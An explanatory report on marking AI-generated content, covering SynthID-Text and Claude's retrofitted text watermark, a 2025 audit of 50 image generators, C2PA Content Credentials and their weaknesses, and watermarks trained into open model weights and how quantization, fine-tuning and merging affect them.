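Google's text watermark also uses a secret key when the model chooses each token, but it relies on tournament sampling instead of boosting a list of tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

In Dathathri and colleagues' simplest illustration, the software draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with repeats, according to the model's own probabilities. The key and the last four tokens determine three scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the token in each pair with the higher score on the first function wins, with ties settled at random. The four winners are paired again and compared on the second function, and the remaining two are compared on the third. The final winner becomes the next token.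 Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds for most of their experiments. Running that many rounds this way would take more than a billion candidates, so it makes sense for the software to calculate the result directly.

The detector recalculates the scores of all the tokens in a passage and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text.

A single round with two candidates shows why this need not distort the model's choices. Suppose the model gives "sturdy" a probability of 60% and "strong" 40%. The software draws one of each 48% of the time. The scoring function ranks "sturdy" higher at some points in the text and "strong" higher at others, so each word wins half of those draws on average, and "sturdy" still comes out 60% of the time. But the average score of the winning token rises from 0.5 to 0.62, which the detector can pick up over a long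 passage. If the model had been 99% sure of one word, the average would have risen only to about 0.505.

The green-list method, by contrast, shifts the probabilities themselves. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual drawback as a modest rise in perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text. SynthID-Text can also strengthen its signal by letting more than two tokens compete in each contest, but this lowers text quality. With only two, the main drawback is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike.

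Google tested the gentler setting on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini assistant and found no meaningful difference in user ratings. Nemecek and colleagues then ran the public version on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark changed the quality of ordinary prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed about the same on Gemma but fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on Llama.

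The detection results were much weaker. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of passages of 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on code. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores, and the trained detector that Google also supplies might do better. Even so, a provider could comply fully with the Code at 200 tokens and still be unable to recognise most of those passages. Bontcheva and colleagues allow for this by letting providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

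### Adding a watermark to older Claude models

Anthropic's Claude models are the clearest example of adding text watermarks to existing models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explained that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text and that support for older models would follow over the coming months. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, which came out in 2024. SynthID-Text changes only how a model's tokens are sampled, so Anthropic did not need to retrain these models to add it.

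On the older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes any of three settings that control how much the model's word choices vary. Anthropic doesn't explain why. One of the settings, temperature, can make the model pick its most likely word nearly every time, which would leave few word choices for the watermark to influence, but that would affect newer models too.

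Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which weakens the watermark. Older models may therefore carry a stronger watermark, though nobody seems to have tested this on products that companies have retrofitted.

Watermarking can also interfere with a method many companies use to speed up large models, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two solutions. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the model down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. A company adding a watermark to an existing service that uses this method has to choose between them.

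Outsiders can't yet tell how well Claude's watermark works because Anthropic gives only certain organisations access to its detector and has not published detection rates. Nemecek and colleagues argue that providers should release matching samples with and without the watermark and disclose their settings, so that others can test the claims about quality and detection. This seems reasonable, as the samples would cost little to produce.

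### Apps that use someone else's model

An app that calls another company's API sends a request and gets back finished text. The model developer's servers compute the probabilities and sample the tokens, so the app cannot apply a green list or a tournament. Some APIs let customers raise or lower the scores of a few chosen tokens, but this falls far short of applying a new, secret list at every step. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, a legal analysis from July 2026, notes that such an app has no obvious place in the model to embed a mark.

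The app could try to mark the text afterwards. Dathathri and colleagues mention two ways of doing this, replacing words with synonyms and inserting special characters, and warn that both can leave noticeable traces. Marking text this way is difficult because text has so little room for invisible changes. A program can slightly lighten or darken any of the more than 260,000 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, but changing one token in a 200-token passage usually means changing a word that the customer will read. In a contract or a set of medical instructions, even a close synonym could be wrong.

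An app maker could also run its own small open-weight model to rewrite each answer with a watermark. This is hard to recommend because it adds cost and gives the customer a weaker model's paraphrase, which may contain new mistakes.

Conventus Law concludes that post-hoc text watermarking has not yet reached the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the standard the AI Act refers to. An app maker will usually want a supplier that marks the text before returning it. In July, Conventus Law could not confirm that any major developer's text watermark covered its API. Anthropic has since said that its watermark does, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company whose app uses a supported Claude model therefore gets watermarked text without changing its own software.

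An app that gets its pictures through an API is much better placed to mark them, because it receives the finished images and can run Pixel Seal or a similar tool before showing them to the customer. It can do this whether or not its supplier has already added a mark.

### Leaving the wrapper out

All these methods depend on software around the model, and whoever runs the weights chooses that software. The best-known example is the image model Stable Diffusion, which the research group CompVis released in August 2022 with a sample script for generating pictures from text. Before saving each picture the model produced, the script called a short function that hid the text "StableDiffusionV1" in the pixels.

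The watermark was a step in a script that anyone could read and edit. A user could delete the line that called the watermarking function, and the model would produce the same pictures without the mark. This took no knowledge of machine learning, and the user didn't have to attack the mark in a finished picture. Other programs could also load the weights and omit the step.

The mark was unreliable even for users who kept the watermarking step. The script used an open-source library called invisible-watermark, and Kazempourradi and colleagues note that, according to the library's documentation, decoding may fail even on unmodified images. Failure to detect a mark in a Stable Diffusion image therefore doesn't prove that somebody disabled the watermarking.

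The same limit applies to text. SynthID-Text is available in a widely used open-source library, so a person who runs Llama at home can watermark its output, but only if they choose to turn the watermark on.

### The audit of 50 image generators

A 2025 study by Rijsbosch and colleagues provides the best evidence of how often companies added marks before the law required them to. The researchers selected 50 popular systems through Google searches, Apple's App Store and the rankings on Hugging Face. They generated at least two pictures with each system, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files for metadata and ran the two watermark detectors they could obtain, Google's and the one for the library that Stable Diffusion used. They also read the systems' documentation and, where possible, their code.

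They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. The rate varied greatly with the provider's relationship to the model:

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a mark | Of these, marked only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App or site built on a named model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model page or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
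| Own-brand app with an undisclosed model | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the 38% as adequate marking, which is generous because the figure includes the five systems that marked only some of their images and six that relied entirely on easily removed metadata. Only Google's Gemini had both metadata and a watermark, and its metadata did not appear to be in the signed C2PA format. None of the 50 systems therefore appeared to have both the signed metadata and the watermark that the Code now requires.

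Services that ran the same family of models could differ in whether they marked pictures. The audit found no mark on pictures from the Hugging Face pages for three versions of Stable Diffusion, while Stability AI's own service, DreamStudio, added a watermark.

Some companies added marks that their suppliers had not. Leonardo.Ai put no detectable mark on pictures from its own model, but the design company Canva, which used a Leonardo.Ai model, added metadata to its pictures. Mistral's assistant Le Chat attached Content Credentials to pictures from a Black Forest Labs model, while Remaker.AI, a site that used the same family of models, put no detectable mark on its pictures. Firms that built on other companies' models could evidently choose to mark their output, at least with metadata.

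The audit probably missed some marks. A company could have used a private, undisclosed watermark that the researchers had no tool to detect. Where an app had no download button, they had to save the picture another way, which may have removed metadata. The figures are also out of date because companies such as OpenAI have since added watermarks. There seems to have been no comparable count of image generators since the marking duty took effect.

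A more recent audit, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), examines text from a commercial language model and describes one test that can look for a green-list watermark without the secret key. The auditor repeatedly gives the model the same choice of words and varies the text before it. If a watermark is active, the few tokens just before the choice should determine which words become more likely, whatever came earlier. The test works only if the model could plausibly choose any of the words, and the auditor can mistake some of the model's ordinary word preferences for a watermark.

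## What can Content Credentials do for output from older models?

Content Credentials can identify an older model's pictures, recordings and videos as AI-generated if the company running the model signs each file before delivering it. The signing software needs only the finished file, so the model's age doesn't matter. Keeping the credentials attached afterwards is much harder, and they are of little use when people run the model's weights at home.

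### How a credential works

The basic unit is the manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and history. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the coalition's technical specification, sets out how software creates one. For a picture from a 2023 image model, an app would take these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One of them gives the app's name and version, the time, and a standard code meaning that a trained model made the picture.
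2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and records it as another assertion.
3. It lists all the assertions in a single document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key that nobody else should have.
5. It packs everything into a manifest and stores this in the image file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.

A program called a validator first uses the certificate to check the signature. It then looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. Finally, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. If all three checks succeed, the picture and the assertions are the ones the app signed.

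The trust list contains certification authorities, organisations that vouch for the owner of a key. Any organisation that runs such an authority and follows C2PA's certificate policy can join the list, according to C2PA (2025). C2PA's *FAQs* explain that these authorities issue certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

That programme is less strict than it sounds. When it began, makers vouched for their own products, according to Trust Over IP's meeting summary, *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), found that certification still depended largely on what makers reported and involved no inspection of their source code.

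*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that a valid signature shows only which key signed the assertions and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that they are true. A dishonest signer could describe a generated picture as a photograph, and the signature would still be valid.

### One picture, from the model to a social network

Suppose a bicycle shop uses the app to make a picture for an advertisement. The 2023 model returns an image with no manifest, so a validator would find nothing at this point.

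The app may have got the image from another company that doesn't sign its output. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added no Content Credentials at the time. The app can still sign the file, because it sent the request and so knows that AI made the image. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) allows an app that receives no manifest from an AI tool to declare the source itself. The app can also add an AI-disclosure assertion that names the model.

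Once the app has signed the picture, a validator shows who signed it, when, and that AI generated it.

The shop's designer then uses an editor that supports the standard to crop the picture and add a price. The editor creates a second manifest recording that it opened an existing picture and that a person changed it, and it keeps the first manifest as part of the history. A validator can check the newest hash against the cropped picture. It can't fully check the earlier hash without the original image, but it can confirm that the editor checked that hash.

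An editor that doesn't support the standard might drop the manifest when it saves the file, and the validator would again find nothing. If the editor copied the old manifest into the changed file, the hash would no longer match. The validator would report a problem, and the picture would look suspicious even though the designer had done nothing wrong.

AI editing tools can cause a different misunderstanding. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who uses AI to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The credential correctly records that AI altered the picture, so viewers may dismiss the whole scene as fake. C2PA lets editors record which area they changed, and Young and colleagues recommend that validators show this area next to a small copy of the original.

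When the shop posts its advertisement, the social network compresses the image again and usually discards the manifest. The network may first read the manifest and display its own "AI-generated" label, but anyone who downloads the picture gets a file without credentials. The network could instead sign a new manifest that records the compression, an option Young and colleagues suggest platforms explore.

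Credentials can disappear even before a file reaches a platform. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button kept them, while right-clicking on a video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

### Why this is the easiest mark to add to a hosted service

Signing a file leaves its pixels and sound unchanged, so a company doesn't have to test for a loss of quality. A flat-coloured logo, which is hard to watermark, is as easy to sign as a detailed photograph. Signing also works for audio, video and PDFs, but not for text copied out of a chat.

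Adding Content Credentials probably costs little for a company that already runs an image generator. C2PA charges no licence fee, and a manifest usually adds only kilobytes to a file. But certification authorities set their own prices for certificates, and the company must take its product through the conformance programme.

Companies that adopted credentials early may have to update them. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Existing certificates on that list remain usable until they expire, but validators have to distinguish them from certificates issued under the newer, stricter programme.

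People keep sharing pictures long after the certificates used to sign them expire. C2PA addresses this with a trusted time stamp, in which an outside service signs a record of when it received the signature data. A validator can then accept the signature years later because it can confirm that the certificate was valid at that time.

Content Credentials do not always work in practice. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They also replaced a picture's time stamp without validators detecting the change. A provider should therefore keep testing old files after it starts signing new ones.

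A company can also sign content it generated years ago, if it still has the files. C2PA allows a manifest to be stored outside the file, and gives existing files as an example of when changing the original may be inappropriate. The signature would carry the date of signing, and its value would depend on the quality of the company's old records.

### Why it fails on a home computer

A company that signs on its own servers can keep the private key from its customers, but on a home computer the customer controls the machine. Young and colleagues explain that the administrator of an ordinary PC can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifests.

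Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but it does much less to stop another program from using it. The owner could use such a program to get a genuine signature for a false statement, such as a claim that an AI picture is a photograph or that a photograph is AI-generated. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's restrictions and confirm that the signing program is running unmodified.

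The Code of Practice waives its key-secrecy rule for local deployment but doesn't waive the signature itself, so a provider of a desktop image generator may have to attach signatures that a determined user could misuse. Young and colleagues worry that such signatures will reduce trust in the more secure ones made on company servers. They recommend certificates that state how secure the signing environment was. C2PA introduced these certificates in version 2.3 of its specification.

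Someone who runs bare weights at home can leave the output unsigned, so they don't need to attack the signing key. They could sign with a certificate they created themselves, but a validator wouldn't find its issuer on the trust list.

### Finding a manifest after somebody has removed it

C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal of a manifest, but the standard does provide a way to recover a lost one. The app gives each picture an identifier, hides it in the picture as a watermark, and then signs the file. It also stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository under the same identifier. If a social network strips the metadata, a validator can read the watermark and retrieve the stored copy.

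*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that the two marks are most useful when connected like this, rather than repeating the same claim. If they disagree, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

The recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that stayed attached to the file. Young and colleagues considered 60 possible combinations of results from checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest was valid or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

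A picture recompressed by a social network will usually fail that test because its bytes have changed. Young and colleagues advise against showing such uncertain results to the general public. Their advice seems too cautious for AI marking, where people care more about whether AI made the picture than whether every byte is original. But a validator should make the uncertainty clear, since attackers can forge watermarks too.

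A fingerprint can also lead to the stored manifest, which could help with older output that the provider kept but never watermarked. However, two different pictures can have matching fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. That review adds to the cost of storage. They don't think fingerprints can provide high confidence.

All of this depends on validators knowing where to look. Bontcheva and colleagues note that signed metadata is the only kind of mark that already has interoperability standards. Their Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a publicly readable signal that identifies the right detector. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video,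 but the final version makes this one of several options.

If neither a manifest nor a watermark turns up, the file's origin remains unknown. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Most files will have no credential until far more companies use the standard.

### Do platforms keep and show credentials?

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters took one Sora video with Content Credentials and posted it to eight large social platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

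One clip is a very small sample, but a larger test that month also gave poor results. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but nothing from other companies' tools, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

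Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Some failures happened because companies stored the same information in different ways. IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, examined the results. Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary IPTC metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA manifests. LinkedIn appeared to read only the manifests and Instagram only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both and could interpret OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's more complex ones.

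IPTC recommends that AI companies write the notice in both places. This makes sense for anyone retrofitting an older generator, because the extra field takes almost no effort to add and some platforms would otherwise miss the notice.

The Washington Post checked whether the credentials remained in the file, while Indicator counted the labels that users could see. A platform can improve its labels and still delete the credentials, so Indicator's better figures for 2026 don't mean downloaded copies have become easier to check. Both outlets ran their tests before the EU's marking duty began, and California's rules requiring large platforms to preserve this data have yet to take effect.

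### The Code's rule on preserving metadata

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a signatory's AI system must keep the metadata marks on any picture a customer gives it to transform, as far as this is technically feasible and the system can recognise the marks under open standards. The provider may still change or replace metadata where necessary to keep it accurate, or for purposes such as security research.

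An older AI photo editor may read only the pixels of an uploaded picture and save the result as a new file, losing the earlier manifest. To preserve the manifest, the provider can leave the model unchanged but has to change the software around it to copy the old manifest into the new file's history.

The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues also requires signatories to prohibit customers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. For free and open-source releases, a notice in the documentation replaces only this prohibition. The Code makes no similar exception to the duty to preserve metadata on pictures that a system transforms, or to its ban on offering or promoting tools for circumventing marks.

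The notice is unlikely to achieve much by itself, and the Code accepts that signatories can't guarantee what people do later. But the notice fits the principle that open-source licences leave users free to modify software.

The Code requires less of social networks, even though they remove many of the marks. It only encourages signatories that operate platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. A small AI company can therefore do everything the Code requires and still have its credentials deleted by a platform that has also signed the Code.

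### Signing real photographs instead

Older open-weight models will keep producing unmarked pictures whatever the law requires. One response is to authenticate genuine photographs when people take them. A camera that supports C2PA records details such as the device and the time, and signs the file before anyone can edit it. A news agency can then show that a picture came from its photographer's camera, even if the makers and users of AI models don't cooperate. Young and colleagues argue that authenticating real material should now be a priority.

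Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature, the M11-P, in October 2023. By early 2026, the Nikon Z6 III, Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and Google's Pixel 10 phone also had it, according to Young and colleagues. *Dream machine* (2026) adds Sony's Alpha 1 II and Alpha 9 III, and editing programs such as Photoshop and Lightroom that can preserve the record. The Pixel 10 was the first device to meet the conformance programme's highest security level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

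Security is still a problem. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, and C2PA's specification makes revocation checks optional. Even a camera with a perfectly protected key could sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image.

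Privacy is a more basic objection. A photographer may not want a picture to reveal where they were or which device they used, especially in a country where taking it was dangerous. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

C2PA replies that its core standard does not attribute content to individuals and that people can choose whether to use it. The standard also lets them remove some sensitive details later. The World Privacy Forum is concerned that companies building the technology into their products may not follow this guidance.

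Privacy protections can also weaken Content Credentials as evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the signed part of the file so that users can remove it. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location there, and an approved validator displayed it without a warning. They argue that additional signatures could let users remove private details without making it possible to insert false ones.

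Cost also limits who can benefit. The cameras on these lists are mostly expensive professional models, and Young and colleagues think trustworthy signing requires a protected area in the device's hardware. Phones may gradually solve this, since many people already own one and the Pixel 10 meets the strictest standard. A camera can sign without an internet connection, which helps people in places where access is poor or the authorities have cut it off.

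The most serious objection is that viewers who come to expect a signature may dismiss genuine pictures that lack one. Almost all photographs from before 2023 are unsigned, as are most taken today. Viewers may, for example, dismiss a real video of police violence because the witness's cheap phone could not sign it. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend making secure signing widely available, teaching people what a missing credential means, and researching how validators should present unsigned files.

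These steps would help, but they can't distinguish an unsigned photograph from the output of an old image model. A newspaper could now sign pictures in its archive, using manifests stored outside the original files. Each signature would show that the newspaper vouches for the picture today, but readers would still have to decide whether to trust the newspaper.

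## Can open weights be made to mark their own output?

A developer can train a watermark into a model's weights, so the model marks its own output without separate software to add the mark. Researchers have done this for images and text. These watermarks often survive the compression used to fit a model onto a smaller computer, but further training and merging with other models weaken them much more. A more basic problem for models already released is that the developer can only mark a new version, and anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

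### A fixed code in every picture

Stable Diffusion and similar image models don't generate pixels directly. They generate a compressed description of the picture, and a smaller network called the decoder turns this into pixels. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, changed only the decoder:

1. They trained one network to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and another, the extractor, to read it back, much as for a post-hoc watermark.
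2. They discarded the first network and kept the extractor.
3. They chose one fixed code and fine-tuned the decoder on fewer than 500 images. The training rewarded pictures from which the extractor could read the code and penalised visible differences from the original decoder's pictures.

The last step took about a minute on one graphics processor. Every picture from the new decoder then carried the code, with no separate marking step for a user to delete.

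To check a picture, the developer counts how many of its 48 bits match the code. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, about three in ten million unmarked pictures will match on 41 or more. The researchers added a step to remove bias in the bits and correlations between them, so that this calculation would hold.

With the threshold set for one false alarm in a billion, the detector found 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of the original image, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. The researchers calculated the false alarm rate from the coin-toss assumption because measuring such a low rate would take billions of pictures.

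Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on a private Meta model, but its decoder came from the same compression network that open alternatives used, so a developer could probably make a marked decoder for an old Stable Diffusion model in an afternoon. Most hobbyists' fine-tuning changes the main network and leaves the decoder alone, so the mark should survive it. However, some Stable Diffusion users swap decoders to improve faces or colours, and they could lose the mark without knowing it was there.

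A later Meta method, DistSeal, can put the mark in the main network instead. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) first train a small network to mark the compressed description, then continue training the image model on marked descriptions until it produces them itself. This should make the mark less dependent on a particular decoder, but it takes far more training. They trained one model for another 100,000 steps, compared with 100 for Stable Signature. They used research models that generate pictures in fixed categories, so their results may not carry over to the text-to-image models that people download.

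### Training a text model to imitate a watermark

Text models have no separate decoder to adjust, so the developer has to change how the model chooses words. The standard method is distillation. The developer runs the original model, the "teacher", with a decoding-time watermark switched on, and trains a copy, the "student", to produce the same probabilities without any watermarking software.

If the teacher's green-list boost raises a word's probability from 50% to 88%, the student learns to give that word 88% without the boost. A simpler variant trains the student on text the teacher has written. In both cases, the developer can check the student's output with the usual token-counting test.

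This is hard to learn because the green list keeps changing. If the list depends on the previous token, the student has to learn a different set of favoured words for every possible previous token. In *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), when the list depended on two tokens, the student's text had an AUC of only 0.54, even with a strong boost. AUC is a detection score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

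A list based on one token worked better. With a boost of 1, detection was 0.99 for the teacher and 0.84 for the student. Doubling the boost raised the student's detection to 0.99, but its perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0, which suggests less natural text.

### Newer designs for text

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, started from an earlier method called GaussMark, which adds small random numbers to one block of the model's weights. These numbers are the secret key. To test a text, the detector works out how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes tend to line up with the key. The score is:

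score = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, σ is the typical size of its numbers, and g is the gradient, the list of changes. For text written without the key, the score behaves like a z-score and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an unmarked model and a marked model each continued a news story about the Dubai stock market. The unmarked model's version scored −0.65 and the marked model's scored 4.51.

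GaussMark needs fairly large random numbers to be detectable, and these damage the writing. MarkTune starts with small ones and strengthens the mark by reinforcement learning. The model writes many passages, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that score highly. A second term in the training objective keeps the model good at predicting human-written text.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, MarkTune detected 96.4% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 78.8% for GaussMark. Perplexity was 5.04, close to the unmarked model's 4.92. MarkTune's detection rate fell to 74% at 100 tokens and 41% at 50.

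Results like these depend heavily on the set-up. In the same tests, Google's SynthID-Text detected 98.6% of 200-token passages, but Nemecek and colleagues found a far lower rate for it using other models and a simple detector. Comparing MarkTune with GaussMark is therefore more informative than either method's percentage alone.

OpenStamp puts the watermark in the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a fixed table of numbers to that layer:

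ΔW = G S P

P rearranges the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. S uses the result to select from a fixed set of green lists, often blending several, and G boosts the tokens on them. Because all three are matrices, the developer can multiply them together in advance and add the product to the existing weights, so the published model has no extra component that a user could delete.

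The detector compares how likely each token is under the marked and the original model. If the marked model gives a token a probability of 12% and the original gives it 10%, that token scores the natural logarithm of 1.2, about 0.18. The detector averages these scores over the passage. It caught at least 99.5% of marked passages that continued scientific papers and books, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the normal score for unmarked text varies with where the text comes from, so a developer has to measure the false positive rate on realistic samples rather than calculate it from theory.

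Xue and colleagues took another approach with OpenMark, which they introduced alongside their OpenMarkX testing platform. A student model trained by distillation often learns a pattern slightly different from the one the detector looks for. OpenMark trains the model and the watermark rule together, so the rule shifts towards patterns the model can learn. On Llama-3-8B, it detected 92% of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers marked three models separately, each detector flagged about 91% to 92% of its own model's output and no more than 1.3% of the others'.

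### What ordinary changes do to the mark

People often modify a downloaded model before they use it, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with watermarks. There are four common changes:

- **Quantization** stores each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- **Pruning** sets some of the less important weights to zero.
- **Fine-tuning** can change all the weights, but a cheap version called LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone.
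- **Merging** combines the weights of two related models, often to get the skills of both.

The table shows the percentage of marked passages that the detector still caught, at a false positive rate of 1%. The rows come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough comparison between designs.

| Design and model | Unchanged | 8-bit quantization | Pruning 20% of weights | Equal merge with the unmarked original | Fine-tuning |
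|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarkTune, Qwen3-4B | 96.4 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 58.4 | Tested only with LoRA |
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 99.8 | 100 | – | – | 100 on news text, 69.9 on answers to instructions |
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | 92 | 77 | 92 | 28 | 17 after 1,500 steps on mathematics |
| Distilled green list, Llama-3-8B, as tested by Xue and colleagues | 83 | 73 | 84 | 12 | 8 after 1,500 steps on mathematics |

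Researchers often describe quantization as harmless to watermarks, but detection rates after quantization depend on the false positive rate allowed. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic study of such changes, found that a distilled green list remained detectable in 98% or 99% of passages even at 4 bits per weight, with a 5% false positive rate allowed. OpenMark's detection rate after 8-bit quantization is 93% at that limit, but only 77% when the limit is 1%.

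The effect of quantization also depends on the watermark's design. At the stricter limit, OpenStamp missed no more passages after quantization than before, while MarkTune went from missing about 4 in 100 to about 25. A developer who expects users to quantize a model, as many will, should test the mark on quantized copies before relying on it.

Fine-tuning does much more damage, which Xue and colleagues traced to the training text. Ordinary writing contains the usual mix of favoured and unfavoured tokens, so training on it pulls the model back towards its unmarked behaviour. When they fine-tuned a marked model on watermarked text instead, the mark remained detectable.

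In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, full fine-tuning on general web text cut detection of the distilled watermark from 99% to 35% after 500 steps and to 22% after 2,500. With LoRA, detection was still 52% after 2,500 steps. After training on mathematics, detection stayed at 99% with LoRA and fell to 55% with full fine-tuning. The researchers measured these rates on news text, and the loss was greater when they tested mathematical writing.

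Bakshi and colleagues saw the same pattern after training marked models to follow instructions. They could detect a distilled watermark in 95% of news passages but in only 9% of answers to instructions. OpenStamp's detection rate on the answers was far higher, but it had also fallen, to about 70%. If a company fine-tunes a marked model to answer customers' questions, the mark is therefore likely to be weakest in those answers.

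Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the finished MarkTune model with LoRA, and the mark remained fairly detectable after 1,500 steps. They did not test full fine-tuning on this model, but another of their experiments suggests it would weaken the mark more. When they gave a model a strong GaussMark watermark and trained all its weights on web text for 1,000 steps, detection fell from 97% to 73%.

Training a model on more watermarked text can make its mark last longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on about nine billion tokens with a watermarked teacher, instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected the mark in 63% of passages, compared with 47% for the usual training, at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a modest gain for more than 200 times as much training, and they acknowledge that doing the same with modern models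 would be expensive.

### Making the mark survive a merge

Merging is popular because it takes little compute and no training data. Someone might merge a model that is good at German with one that is good at mathematics, or merge a specialised model with its parent to recover general skills that fine-tuning damaged.

Merging a watermarked model with an unmarked relative weakens the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues mixed a distilled model with its unmarked original in different proportions. At a 5% false positive rate, detection was 98% when the original made up a tenth of the mix, 50% when it made up half, and 4%, no better than chance, when it made up nine tenths.

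In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a student model to imitate a watermarked teacher. At every step, they temporarily merge the student with the unmarked original in a random proportion, then adjust the student so that the merged model imitates the teacher more closely. The student therefore learns a watermark that still works after merging dilutes it.

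This training raised detection after merging with SLERP, a common merging method, by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, detection on English text was 98.0%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation, so the gain didn't come from a stronger initial mark. The training used only simple averaging, but the improvement carried over to two more complicated merging methods.

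Merging could even repair some of the damage fine-tuning does to the mark. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model separately on German and mathematics, which reduced detection in each subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. When they merged the two versions, they detected the mark more often than in either one alone. Both versions came from the same marked parent, so the merge seems to have strengthened what they still shared.

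They did not test long chains of merges or the more aggressive merging methods that discard many changes and enlarge the rest. They also left SynthID and models larger than eight billion parameters for future work. Xue and colleagues tested OpenMark only in merges with the original, unmarked model.

Scharff and colleagues don't consider merges with unmarked models typical. That is reasonable for a model marked from the start, because its descendants would all come from a marked parent. But if a developer released a marked version of an old model, users could merge it with thousands of unmarked relatives, so the hardest cases in these experiments would be quite common.

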